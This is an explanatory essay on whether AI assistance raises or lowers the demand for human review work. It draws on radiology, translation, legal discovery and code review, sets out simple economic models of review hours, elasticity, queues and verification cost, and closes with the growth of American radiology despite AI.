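# Does AI assistance reduce or increase the demand for human review work?

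## What counts as review work, and how is demand for it measured?

Review work is paid human effort spent judging whether a piece of work is right, whether a person or a machine made it. A programmer who reads a colleague's code before it goes live is doing review work. So is a lawyer who goes through a company's emails and decides which ones the other side may see. Software has done parts of these jobs for decades. Now that AI systems write fluent text and working code, many people who used to write these themselves spend part of their day checking what a machine wrote. People disagree about whether these changes leave humans with more checking to do or less.

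The same tool can both reduce and increase demand for review work, so its net effect is not obvious. Deena Mousa gives an example from before today's AI in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, published in Works in Progress. When American hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists needed less time for each scan, and doctors ordered more scans. Total reading time rises or falls depending on which change is larger, which depends on how strongly buyers respond when a service gets cheaper or quicker. Review hours can also fall because people decide to check only some of the work, even if each check takes as long as before.

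### Four trades that check things for a living

In radiology, a technologist usually operates the scanner, and a radiologist, a doctor with years of specialist training, interprets the images and writes a report. The doctor who ordered the scan mostly relies on that report. According to the patient guide *What does a radiologist do?*, when doctors tell patients they have reviewed their scans, they usually mean they have read the report or gone over the images with the radiologist. In the United States, the public insurer Medicare can pay for the reading separately from the scan, according to SCMR, a professional society for heart imaging. In Britain, the National Health Service (NHS) employs radiologists and buys extra readings from outside companies. A missed tumour delays treatment, and the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* cites about a 10% increase in the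 risk of death for each month's delay in some cancer settings. Misses are not rare, with or without AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites a day-to-day error rate of 3–5%, which would come to some 40 million errors a year worldwide.

Translation has a more formal division of labour. Under the international standard, ISO's *Translation services* (2015), the translator first checks the draft, and then a second person, the reviser, compares it with the original. Some jobs add a subject specialist who reads only the translated text. The client pays for all of these steps together. How much harm an error does depends on the text. A clumsy sentence in a brochure does little, but according to Health Tech World's *Why common translation tools won't cut it in medtech*, staff at a Berlin hospital took the English label "non-modular cemented" to mean "without cement", and 47 patients received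 the wrong knee implant.

In American lawsuits, each side can demand documents that bear on the dispute, a process called discovery. The other side's lawyers must then carry out document review, going through emails and files to find what was demanded. They also look for privileged documents, chiefly confidential exchanges between lawyer and client, which they may withhold. The side that hands over the documents normally pays for this review. IAALS's *Allocating the Costs of Discovery* traces that presumption to a 1978 Supreme Court decision, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2025) adds that a judge may shift the cost to protect a party from undue burden.

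A mistake in that reading can be irreversible. In *US v McDermott*, lawyers for a company called Arena gave their software a wrong instruction, so it labelled thousands of privileged documents as harmless, and a cursory quality check caught none of them. Steptoe's *Check Your Parachute* reports that in August 2026 the judge held that Arena had given up privilege over all of the roughly 5,400 documents. According to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Finds Waiver of Privilege Despite Inadvertent Disclosure* (2025), a Delaware court ruled similarly in October 2025 after a lawyer skipped the final check of a file before sending it, although violations of court orders and deadlines also contributed to that ruling.

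Before a code change joins a software team's shared program, the programmer submits it as a pull request, and a colleague reads it, asks for corrections and approves it. The employer pays both of them, usually out of the same budget, so the review seldom has a price of its own. Errors that the reviewer misses create more work later. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) describes a team whose bug-fix requests grow and whose senior engineers spend more of their time repairing code that had looked fine. How closely a change needs checking depends mostly on how much it could break, which Osmani calls its "blast radius" in *Agentic Code Review*.

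### AI as reader and AI as maker

AI is used in these trades in two ways. In radiology and lawsuits, it helps with the reading itself by marking suspicious spots on scans or ranking documents by likely relevance. The scans and emails would exist without the software, so people have one fewer item to read each time they let it decide one alone.

In translation and software development, people shift from producing the work to checking what AI produces, so every page or code change it generates adds something to check. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes the same change across office work as a move from composing to auditing. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) saw it at the more than twenty companies they studied, where workers increasingly supervised tasks they used to do.

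Under this second arrangement, review work can grow while total work shrinks. For example, a translator might need 60 minutes for a page and a reviser another 15. If a machine drafts the page instead and one person corrects the draft in 30 minutes, checking time doubles and total labour falls from 75 minutes to 30. People in the same office could therefore accurately report either more reviewing or less work.

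The example also shows where the definition is unclear. Correcting a machine's draft, called post-editing, mixes judging with rewriting, and translators disagree about which it is. The ISO standard excludes raw machine output plus post-editing from its scope. That standard is due for revision, and Balbo's *Planned Revision of ISO 17100* reports a debate over whether post-editing should count as revision or as an unrevised first translation. The answer affects a good deal of paid work, because one person per text is enough if post-editing counts as revision, while a second person would have to revise the text if it counts as first translation. A separate standard covers post-editing. DIN's *Translation services* (2026), a draft that the German standards body opened to public comment in September, widens that standard's subject from machine translation to "non-human translation output".

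Two arguments suggest that using AI to produce work will create a glut of checking. Monperrus argues that code review depended on authors and reviewers working at similar, human speeds, and that machines have ended this balance. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, base their model on this asymmetry. In the model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, while human time sets a minimum cost for verifying the result. That minimum is an assumption, though, and its level is debatable. AI can also help with the checking, and its role varies within professions as well as between them. Some radiology departments already use AI to draft reports, which radiologists then check, and some software teams use AI to review pull requests.

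### Counting the hours

Four quantities describe how much review takes place. Volume (V) is the number of items that could be reviewed, such as scans, translated words, documents or code changes. The human-reviewed share (s) is the fraction of them that a person checks at all. Time per item (t) is the human time spent on each item that gets a check. Multiplying them gives total review hours:

H = V × s × t

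A hypothetical office receives 1,000 items a week and spends six minutes checking each one, for a total of 100 hours. AI then cuts the time per item to four minutes.

| | Items (V) | Share checked (s) | Minutes per item (t) | Hours (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 100% | 6 | 100 |
| AI, same volume | 1,000 | 100% | 4 | 67 |
| AI, higher volume | 1,800 | 100% | 4 | 120 |
| AI, higher volume, half checked | 1,800 | 50% | 4 | 60 |

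Cutting the time per item by a third saves hours only if volume grows by less than half; at 1,500 items, the office is back at 100 hours. In the last row, hours drop from 120 to 60, well below the original 100, mostly because 900 items a week now go out without anyone looking at them. A manager who saw only the payroll might attribute the drop to the faster tool.

The formula is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything. It is useful for checking any claim that AI "saves review time", because readers can ask which of the three factors changed and whether anyone measured the other two.

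Volume is a flawed measure of demand because it counts all items equally. A complex CT scan can take far longer to read than a plain X-ray, and complex scans made up 28% of British imaging in the Royal College of Radiologists' latest census, up from 22% in 2019. A shift like that also distorts average time per item, which rises even if nobody reads more slowly. American medicine adjusts for differences between services by weighting each one in "relative value units", which the American College of Radiology's *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule* explains are assigned for the doctor's work, the practice's running costs and liability insurance. Software has no such scale in common use, so people count pull requests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system at the payments company Stripe that produces more than 1,300 a week, and points out that this count doesn't measure how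 deeply anyone reviewed them or how many defects got through.

The human-reviewed share seems the clearest of the three measures, but it depends on what counts as a check, such as whether to include the quality-control step Arena's lawyers had. Rules can also fix the share. When AI only assists, American regulations require a licensed physician to read and sign for the scan, so the share stays at 100% however good the software becomes, and only the time per item (t) can fall. When two radiologists independently read the same image, known as double reading, the share is still 100% and t is the sum of both reading times, so replacing one reader with software lowers t.

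Time per item is a poor measure of how careful a review was. If a review takes four minutes with an AI tool instead of six without one, the tool may be helping the reviewer catch more errors, or the reviewer may have learned to trust it and stopped looking hard. For this reason, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recommends that regulators define human oversight requirements by detection and intervention rates rather than staff numbers. H also leaves out the time spent repairing errors that reviewers missed, so a team can lower H this month but spend more time on repairs later.

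### Why headcount misleads

The number of people in an occupation is a poor measure of review hours, though most public argument about AI and jobs uses it because statistical offices and professional bodies collect it. Among NHS radiologists, for example, consultants (the senior grade) spend 48% of their time reading and reporting scans, and 41% of them work less than full time, according to the Royal College of Radiologists. If both spend the average share of their time on this work, a full-time consultant on a 42-hour contract supplies about 20 hours of reading a week, and one on the typical part-time contract of 31 hours supplies about 15. Heads of department also estimate that their own staff report only 62% of CT scans within contracted hours, and that overtime and outside companies cover the rest. Around three in ten NHS consultants also work part time for such companies, which adds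 to the reading done but not to the headcount.

Headcount can also rise while each item gets less attention. The NHS consultant workforce grew 4.3% between 2024 and 2025, while the number of complex scans in England grew 9%. Not counting overtime or outsourcing, that leaves roughly 4% less staff time for each complex scan.

H measures only the review that people do, which can be less than the review that is wanted. When reviewers are scarce, unmet demand appears in vacancies, backlogs and rising pay. Estimates of need measure something else, because a post that patients need but no hospital will fund is not demand in the economist's sense. The Royal College of Radiologists calculates that the country lacks 2,313 full-time consultants for safe and effective care, yet 38% of departments had a hiring freeze in 2025.

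Pay is an ambiguous measure of demand because it responds to several things at once. It may rise because buyers want more review or because few people can do it. A rate per word or per scan can fall without reducing hourly earnings if the time per item falls as fast. Pay also varies with the kind of checking. Armstrong and Shah note that people who supervise nuclear plants and aircraft generally earn well, while those who mind automated factory machines often do not.

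Waiting time can worsen even when total hours stay flat. Bartolucci and Vivo show this with a standard result from the mathematics of queues. For a single reviewer whose items arrive at random moments, the average wait before the reviewer starts on an item is

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m

where m is the average time an item takes, ρ is the fraction of the reviewer's time that is busy, and c² measures how unequal the items are (the variance of their times divided by m²). Let the items average 30 minutes and keep the reviewer busy 80% of the time. If each takes exactly 30 minutes, c² is zero and the average wait is one hour. If nine in ten take 10 minutes and the tenth takes three and a half hours, the average is still 30 minutes and the reviewer works the same hours, but c² is 4 and the wait is five hours.

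Bartolucci and Vivo argue that AI tends to create this second pattern, because most drafts pass after a quick look but a few come back for long repairs, which their model counts as part of the time an item takes. The average time per item can then fall while the queue gets longer. They suggest that hiring may not shorten the queue, because the bottleneck is often a small group of senior reviewers or specialists, and a firm can add staff without expanding that group.

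## When would AI raise the demand for reviewers, and when would it lower it?

Whether AI raises or lowers review hours depends first on whether it makes the work cheaper to produce or quicker to check. If the work is cheaper to produce, people buy more of it, and there is more to check. If it is quicker to check, people also buy more, because the price includes checking, but each item takes less of a reviewer's time. Review hours then rise only if purchases grow enough to outweigh the time saved on each item.

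Let p be the cost of producing one item, w the reviewer's hourly wage and t the hours that one review takes. If someone reviews every item, each one costs

c = p + w·t

and review's share of that cost is θ = w·t/c. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Assume for now that ε is the same at every price, that sellers pass all savings on to buyers, and that the reviewer's wage doesn't change.

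Suppose AI lowers the production cost by 1%. Production makes up 1 − θ of the total cost, so the price falls by (1 − θ)% and volume rises by ε(1 − θ)%. Review time per item doesn't change, so review hours rise by the same percentage as volume. They increase for any ε above zero, even if buyers barely respond to the lower price.

If AI instead lowers review time by 1%, the price falls by θ% and volume rises by εθ%. Each item takes 1% less time to review, so review hours change by (εθ − 1)%. Hours rise only if εθ exceeds 1. If review makes up a fifth of the cost, ε would have to be above 5, meaning that a 1% price cut would have to raise volume by more than 5%.

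Suppose an item costs 80 to produce and 20 to review, and ε is 1. Cutting the production cost to 20 lowers the price from 100 to 40, so volume and review hours both grow to 2.5 times their old level. Halving review time instead lowers the price only to 90, so volume rises by 11% and review hours fall by 44%. The table gives review hours for other elasticities, with 100 as the level before AI.

| Elasticity (ε) | Production cut from 80 to 20 | Review time halved | Both |
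|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 158 | 53 | 91 |
| 1 | 250 | 56 | 167 |
| 2 | 625 | 62 | 556 |

The results in the second column barely change, because review is too small a part of the price for the saving to affect demand much. The threshold of 5 is also slightly too low for a cut this large. Review's share of the price shrinks as review gets quicker, so halving review time would raise review hours only if ε were above about 6.6.

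When ε is 1, buyers spend the same total at any price, so review hours rise in proportion to review's share of the spending, which goes from 20% to 50% when production gets cheaper. Hours therefore rise whenever AI cuts production cost by a larger percentage than review time. In the example, review time would also have to fall by three quarters to bring hours back to where they started. Even free production could only raise review's share from 20% to 100%, which would mean five times the original hours. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovery by AI, applies the same arithmetic to a research budget. The number of candidate ideas a lab can generate and check is the budget divided by the combined cost of generating and verifying one, so once verification makes up most of that cost, cheaper generation adds few ideas.

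### Where the rule breaks

There may be too few reviewers to meet the extra demand. When production costs 20 per item, buyers in the example want 2.5 times as many review hours. If no more hours are available, the reviewers' wage rises until the price is back at 100 and buyers want only the original volume. Review then costs 80 per item. The wage has quadrupled, and the whole saving goes to reviewers, who work the same hours as before. If the hours on offer instead rise in proportion to the wage, both go up by about 79%. The first case is more realistic over a year or two in trades where training takes many years, and the second is more realistic over a longer period.

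Sellers may also keep the savings. If they pass on only half of the 60 saved in production, the price falls to 70 and review hours rise by 43% instead of 150%. Code written and reviewed inside a company has no price, so the effect on review hours depends on how many more changes managers ask for when each one takes less of a programmer's time.

Sometimes the volume of material to review can't grow much. A lawsuit involves a limited number of emails, and reading them faster does not create more. Within a single case, ε is therefore close to zero, as in the top row of the table, and any cut in reading time reduces hours almost one for one.

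Finally, the firm may stop reviewing some items. If it checks only a share s of them, the average cost becomes p + w·s·t, so checking half the items has the same effect on cost and hours as halving the time per check. Cheap production makes skipping review more tempting. Before AI, a firm that reviewed nothing could lower its price from 100 to 80. With AI, it could lower its price from 40 to 20, half the price of a competitor that reviews every item.

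The firm pays for review to avoid the cost of errors, which depends on how good the AI is. Suppose an error costs 500 and a reviewer catches 80% of errors. If one item in ten is wrong, checking an item costs 20 and prevents an expected loss of 40. If one in a hundred is wrong, the same check prevents an expected loss of only 4, so it is no longer worth paying for. Better AI can therefore reduce review hours even if reviewers work no faster.

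### From coal to bank tellers

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would raise Britain's consumption of coal, because cheap steam power would find so many new uses. People now often cite this argument, known as Jevons's paradox, to claim that AI will create more work. Coal was one input into steam power, as review time is one input into a finished item, so Jevons was in effect claiming that ε·θ was above 1 for coal. When AI writes drafts, review hours rise without the paradox, because cheaper production raises them even when demand is weak. The paradox is needed only when AI speeds up the checking, and there the condition is hard to meet. American radiology may have met this condition after film, when the number of scans grew.

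James Bessen's *AI and Jobs* (2018) examines the same question for whole industries. In Bessen's basic model, labour is the only cost, so θ is 1 and employment grows with productivity if ε is above 1. The same condition applies to review when AI cuts production cost and review time by equal percentages.

Bessen's historical case is manufacturing. Output per hour in American cotton textiles grew nearly 30-fold during the 19th century, but consumption of cotton cloth grew 100-fold, so the industry needed more workers. Later productivity gains reduced employment. Bessen argues that this happened because people value some uses of a product more than others. When cloth is expensive, a price cut brings in many buyers who had gone without, but once people have enough clothes and curtains, further cuts lead them to buy little more. Bessen estimates that the elasticity of demand for cotton fell from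 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, for steel from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007.

These estimates fit the data closely, but the method partly determines their direction. Bessen assumes that the values people place on a product follow a lognormal distribution, which means that elasticity always falls as the price falls. The assumption does not determine when elasticity crosses 1, however, and the data place that crossing within the period studied.

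Where review is a fifth of the cost, faster checking creates more review hours only if demand elasticity is above 5. The early car market would have passed that threshold, but early cotton and steel would not. Review markets may differ from all three. Still, the pattern suggests that review hours are most likely to grow where there are large unmet needs, such as texts that nobody could afford to translate, and that the response to lower prices will weaken once buyers have met those needs.

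The best-known modern example is the bank teller. According to econlife's *Creative Destruction from ATMs* (2015), which draws on Bessen's figures, the number of ATMs in the United States rose from 60,000 in 1985 to 352,000 in 2002, while the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 to 527,000. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) attributes the increase in tellers partly to banks opening more branches, which were cheaper to run because each needed fewer tellers.

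That is an elastic response to a labour-saving machine, though a modest one, since teller numbers grew by less than 10% in 17 years. Teller numbers are also a poor measure of demand for the task that the machines took over. In an article for an International Monetary Fund magazine, Bessen describes how handling cash became less important and tellers spent more time building relationships with customers and selling them financial products. Translators or radiologists could likewise keep their job titles while their work changes. Teller employment later fell steeply, once customers could bank on their phones and had less use for branches.

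Bessen has also pointed to paralegals, whose numbers grew alongside document-search software, as evidence that automation need not eliminate jobs. The argument applies only while people still do part of the work. If software does all of it, more work creates no hours for people. Bessen found that complete automation had been rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, only elevator operators disappeared mainly because of automation. Bessen limits the forecast to 10 or 20 years, because AI might later replace people completely in many more occupations.

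### Displaced tasks and new ones

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2018), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo object to the assumption that technology makes workers more productive at everything they do. In their framework, a product requires many tasks, and automation moves some of them from people to machines. They distinguish three effects on labour demand, which they measure as total wages. Automation displaces people from tasks, which lowers labour's share of the value produced. It also lowers costs and expands output, which raises demand for labour in the remaining tasks. New tasks in which people have an advantage also raise demand for labour.

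In this framework, AI that drafts a text displaces the writer, while AI that reads scans or emails displaces the reviewer. If nobody checked such texts before, checking an AI draft is a new task. If a colleague already checked them, it is a task that remains with people and grows in volume. The framework can't predict how large the new tasks will be.

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that "so-so" automation, which is just good enough to replace people but saves little money, threatens workers most. In the earlier example, suppose software halves the reviewer's time but costs 8 per item. The price falls only from 100 to 98, so volume rises by 2% and review hours fall by 49%. Free software with the same effect would have cut hours by slightly less, 44%.

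Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the United States, displacement accelerated and the creation of new tasks slowed over the three decades before their paper. Growth in labour demand per head fell from 2.4% a year in 1947–1987 to 1.33% a year afterwards, with almost no growth since the late 1990s. They infer these effects from industry-wide data, which show that new tasks can fail to keep up with displacement but do not measure demand for review specifically.

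The tasks left for reviewers may also be the hard ones. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating companies' approval procedures, points out that the success rate on routine cases does not measure how expensive the exceptions are. Suppose reviewers handle 1,000 items in 100 hours, and AI takes over the 800 easiest, which took three minutes each. That removes 80% of the items but only 40 of the 100 hours. The remaining 200 items take 18 minutes each, three times the previous average.

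### Bottlenecks

Another group of models assumes that tasks depend on one another. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed the "O-ring" theory of production, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this theory the qualities of all the tasks multiply, so one bad step can ruin the product. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Alex Imas gives the example that nobody wants a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

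When a product works only if every step succeeds, the steps people still do become more valuable as AI gets better at the others. If a product takes ten steps and a person does the last one, the other nine might each succeed 90% of the time. All nine would then succeed only 39% of the time, so care over the tenth step would often be wasted on a product that had already failed. If AI raises each of the nine to 99%, all nine succeed 91% of the time, and the same care is worth more than twice as much.

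*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows that workers' income can rise when machines take over part of a job. In its model, a worker has a fixed amount of time, and each task that a machine takes over frees some of it for the tasks still done by hand. In review, this means that the review time t is partly a choice. If the employer lets a translator keep the time saved by not typing the first draft, the translator could spend longer checking it, and review hours would rise even with the same number of pages.

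The O-ring model fits review imperfectly, however. Unlike an ordinary task, which adds value to every product, a check adds value only when it finds something wrong or gives the buyer a reason to trust the result. Better work upstream can make a check less valuable, as in the earlier calculation with errors. The O-ring argument is strongest when reviewers also contribute their own judgement, as when a radiologist advises on what to do about a finding.

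In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), Demirer, Horton and colleagues describe how AI can also reduce checking by removing the points in a process where checks happen. They treat a job as a sequence of steps and let a firm join neighbouring AI steps into a chain, so that a person verifies only the output of the last step. One of their examples is a data scientist who used to build an analysis and then draft a report. If AI does both, the data scientist checks only the report. Demirer and colleagues assume that this takes no longer than checking a report based on a human's analysis.

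Suppose AI does a task in three steps and gets each step right 90% of the time. Each check takes ten minutes and catches any failure, and failed work is run again. Checking every step takes about 33 minutes on average. Running all three steps and checking only the final result takes about 14 minutes, even though all three steps succeed together only 73% of the time. If AI gets each step right only half the time, checking only the final result takes 80 minutes on average, compared with 60 for checking every step. Improvements in AI can therefore have little effect on review work for a while and then remove several checks at once.

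Demirer and colleagues test the model against records of which tasks people give to AI. They find that steps done by AI cluster together more than they would by chance, and that people are more likely to give AI the same kind of step when they also give it the neighbouring steps. These findings support the idea of chains but don't test the assumption about checking. That assumption seems the weakest part of the argument, because a well-written report can hide a mistake in the underlying data. If the reader has to reconstruct the analysis to find the mistake, checking uses up much of the time AI saved.

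### The argument that verification stays expensive

Catalini and colleagues expect human checking to become the main limit on what an economy can safely do with AI. In their model, firms hand a task to AI once growing computing power has pushed the cost of automating it below the human wage. Verifying the result costs

c_H = w × t_fb / S

where w is the expert's wage, t_fb is the time until anyone can tell whether the result was right, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code will not compile, but an investor may wait years to learn that a company was a bad bet. A firm can afford to verify a task only if c_H is below its verification budget B.

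Tasks therefore fall into four groups. Catalini and colleagues consider tasks safe if they are cheap to automate and affordable to verify. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall into what they call the "Runaway Risk Zone". The other two groups still need human workers, and only one of them contains work that people can afford to check. More computing power lets firms automate more tasks, but it doesn't make those tasks more affordable to verify. With enough computing power, firms can automate everything, while the verified share stays at whatever people can afford to check.

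Experience can also decline, because AI takes over the routine work that juniors learn from. In the simplified model, the long-run stock of experience is proportional to the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice, so halving that time eventually halves experience and doubles the cost of each check at a given wage. Experts also speed up automation by checking, because their corrections become training data for the next system.

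Catalini and colleagues argue that competition discourages firms from holding back AI until they can verify its output. A firm that waits loses sales immediately, while much of the harm from unverified work falls on other people or appears years later. Verification is also partly a public good, since the tools and precedents that one firm pays for help its competitors. A firm that bears only a small part of the harm from its errors checks too little. Catalini told MIT Sloan that, for the same reason, calls to restrict AI to assisting people are unlikely to hold.

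Reviewers would not necessarily lose their jobs. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to keep paying for experts where mistakes are expensive to the firm itself, as in healthcare, finance and defence. Elsewhere, they expect firms to check only a sample of the work or none of it. In H = V × s × t, the share checked (s) falls while volume (V) grows, so total hours (H) could rise or fall. Strict liability would raise B and therefore the demand for reviewers.

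The argument is theoretical, and Catalini and colleagues do not estimate its main quantities. Their cost of verification also covers more than reviewing time. They count the whole period in which an error could go unnoticed, reasoning that the expert remains responsible for the outcome, so an hour spent reading an investment plan can count as years of verification. That may be a fair way to account for risk, but it makes verification look much scarcer than a count of reviewers' hours would.

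The best objection is that AI also makes verification cheaper. Catalini and colleagues consider this in an extension of the model, where the cost of verifying is the lower of the human cost and a machine cost that falls with computing power. With enough computing power, the machine cost is lower and the difference between the two cost curves disappears. They reply that the apparent saving is misleading because an AI checker tends to share the blind spots of the AI that did the work. This is plausible, but they assume the effect is large and do not measure it.

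Catalini and colleagues' conclusion that verification remains expensive also depends on how they define it. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a program passes an automated test, they count it as execution instead. Verification is then by definition the part that machines can't yet do, so it remains expensive. The practical question is how large that part is, and it differs greatly between tasks. For mathematical proofs, they acknowledge that checking is far easier than producing the result.

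Better presentation can shorten review even when a person still does the checking. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) observes that the author of a scientific paper structures its argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If ten extra minutes of structuring save each of 20 readers five minutes, the readers save 100 minutes. An AI system could do that structuring at almost no cost, which would cut t for every reader.

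AI checkers can replace more human review when their errors are more independent of those made by the system they check. Suppose an AI system gets 10% of items wrong and a second system checks them. If the checker misses one error in ten, 1% of all items contain an undetected error. If the two systems have similar blind spots and the checker misses six in ten, 6% do. A firm that sends people only the items the checker flags would save about as many hours in either case, but its reviewers would never see the errors the checker missed.

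## Why has the demand for radiologists grown alongside AI?

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He expected AI to outperform them within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, the United States has more radiologists, they earn more, and employers struggle to fill vacancies.

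*Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports that Hinton now says his forecast was too broad, that it concerned only image analysis, and that it was wrong about timing but not direction. In a talk summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he put the timing error at about a factor of three, which would move the five-year forecast to around 2031. The economist Joshua Gans, who was present in 2016, argues that Hinton's advice was bad even if the forecast eventually comes true, because a doctor who ignored the advice and began a five-year residency that year finished in 2021, in time for a shortage.

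### What happened after the forecast

American hospitals offered 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025, a record at the time, and 1,239 in 2026, according to matching-scheme figures on the radiology news site AuntMinnie (2026). Including interventional radiology, in which doctors use images to guide procedures, the 2026 total was 1,478, up 5% in a year, according to Radiology Business' *News Alert* (2026). Fewer students are applying, but nearly all the posts still fill. Applicants to the main diagnostic programmes fell from 2,014 in 2023 to 1,759 in 2025, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025), and to 1,741 in 2026. Francis Deng, the radiologist who analysed the 2025 figures, guesses that the fall is due partly to worry about AI and partly to the stiff competition of earlier years.

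The workforce has grown too, but slowly. Imaging Technology News (2024) reports that the number of radiologists enrolled with Medicare rose 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Most of that growth only kept up with the population. Using a different count, Yale researchers found 11.1 radiologists per 100,000 people in 2010 and 11.5 in 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. In *Physicians and Surgeons*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of radiologist jobs will rise 3%, from 28,700 in 2025 to 29,600 in 2035, the same rate as for all occupations and slightly less than for doctors as a whole.

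Pay has risen faster. The Bureau's median was $420,860 in May 2025. A survey by the medical site Medscape found an average of $571,000 for 2025, up 9% in a year (cited in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). One job board listed 4,333 open posts in March 2026, and posts took an average of 130 days to fill. Departures may account for some of the rise in pay, since the American College of Radiology reports that the share of radiologists leaving the workforce each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. But departures alone would have shrunk the workforce, and it grew while pay rose, so demand must have grown.

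The number of scans grew faster than the number of people reading them. Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden* (2025) describes a study of 46 million scans at about 170 American sites. Between 2018 and early 2024, the number of scans rose by about 31% and the number of working radiologists by nearly 24%. The average radiologist read 49.1 scans a day at the start and 49.4 at the end, and worked about 5% fewer days. Combined with the growth in radiologists, those averages would account for only an 18% rise in scans, so the figures probably don't all describe the same group of radiologists. Workloads also varied widely, with the busiest quarter going from 57 scans a day to 74 and the least busy from 79 to 54.

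Results also take longer to arrive. For Medicare outpatients, the time between a scan and its interpretation rose by 177% between 2014 and 2024, according to AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024*, and by 27% in the final year, according to Imaging Technology News (2026). But the average wait was short, at 0.109 days (about two and a half hours) over the years to 2023, according to HealthDay's *2014 to 2023 saw increase in imaging turnaround time* (2026). The researchers suggest that radiologists may be working at or near full capacity.

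### Why people still read every scan

Most AI tools for radiology answer one question about one type of image. A program that finds rib fractures on a chest CT doesn't check the lungs or the heart, so a radiologist still has to read the whole scan. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 AI devices, three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. These tools cover less of the work than that number suggests, because about 60% of radiology models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which make up a minority of American scans, according to Works in Progress. Accuracy can also drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply the training data, so each department would have to test a tool again before relying on it.

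This explanation fits the past decade well but may not last, because developers are now building models that describe a whole image. Rishi Seth, a radiologist who works for Rad AI, a company that sells software to radiologists, says in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* that these models show promise but still have significant gaps.

People who doubt that AI will replace radiologists often say that reading scans is less than half of the job. They usually cite a 2012 study of three hospitals, which found that staff radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and about 18% talking with colleagues. A reader of the Works in Progress essay objected that the 64% not spent on images includes meals and personal time, as well as teaching and interventional procedures, which many radiologists don't do. The reader thought interpreting images was probably most of the work for the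 typical radiologist whom people imagine AI replacing. The British figure of 48% for NHS consultants lies between the two views.

Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that when AI automates one or two tasks, doctors spend more time on the others, much as bank tellers did. The variety of radiologists' work helps to explain why Hinton was wrong about employment, but it can't explain why there is more image reading to do.

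American rules do more to protect radiologists' role in reading scans. The FDA requires the maker of software that assists a doctor to show only that it performs as well as a tool already on the market. The maker of software that works alone must also show that it will reject any scan that is blurry, comes from an unusual machine or is of a kind it can't read reliably. The standard is higher because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. In addition, the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, so a hospital that left the reading to software would lose the fee.

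Malpractice insurers are another obstacle to using AI without a physician's review. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers worry that one faulty program could produce many claims at once. According to Works in Progress, standard contracts now often cover only interpretations that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer sells an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Manufacturers that trust their products can overcome this obstacle by accepting the liability themselves. The maker of one autonomous eye-screening tool already does so if clinics follow its label instructions.

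These rules help to explain why AI has not reduced the human-reviewed share, but they don't create any scans.

### Why there are more scans

Older people have more scans, and the large generation born after the Second World War is now passing 65. Issue Number One, a student publication at the City University of New York, cites a finding that older people use imaging at least twice as much as everyone else.

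Ageing seems to explain only a small part of the recent increase, however. The Radiology Business article *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction* reports projections, based partly on population growth and ageing, that imaging will grow by 17–27% over 30 years. That is less than 1% a year, while scans at the 170 sites grew by nearly 5% a year. Ageing may be adding more scans now than it will later, and those sites may have taken patients from competitors. Even so, most of the growth probably comes from doctors ordering more scans for similar patients.

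Doctors order scans for several reasons unrelated to AI. Eric Christensen, research director of the Neiman Institute, a health policy group linked to the American College of Radiology, told Issue Number One that a busy emergency doctor may find it easier to order a scan than to do a full examination. Doctors also order scans to protect themselves from lawsuits. Some earn money from them. Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Higher Imaging Use When Ordering Clinicians Interpret Their Own Imaging* (2026) reports that the odds of a scan after an office visit were 188% higher when the ordering clinician also interpreted it. Part of that difference may be because clinicians whose patients need many scans are more likely to learn to read them.

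### What the end of film shows about demand

The move from film to digital images is the best historical test of whether faster reading increases demand for imaging. Within a year of going filmless, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans, according to a study cited by Works in Progress. The median wait for an X-ray report also fell from 76 hours to 38 for emergency patients who had been sent home. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per insured American rose by 60%.

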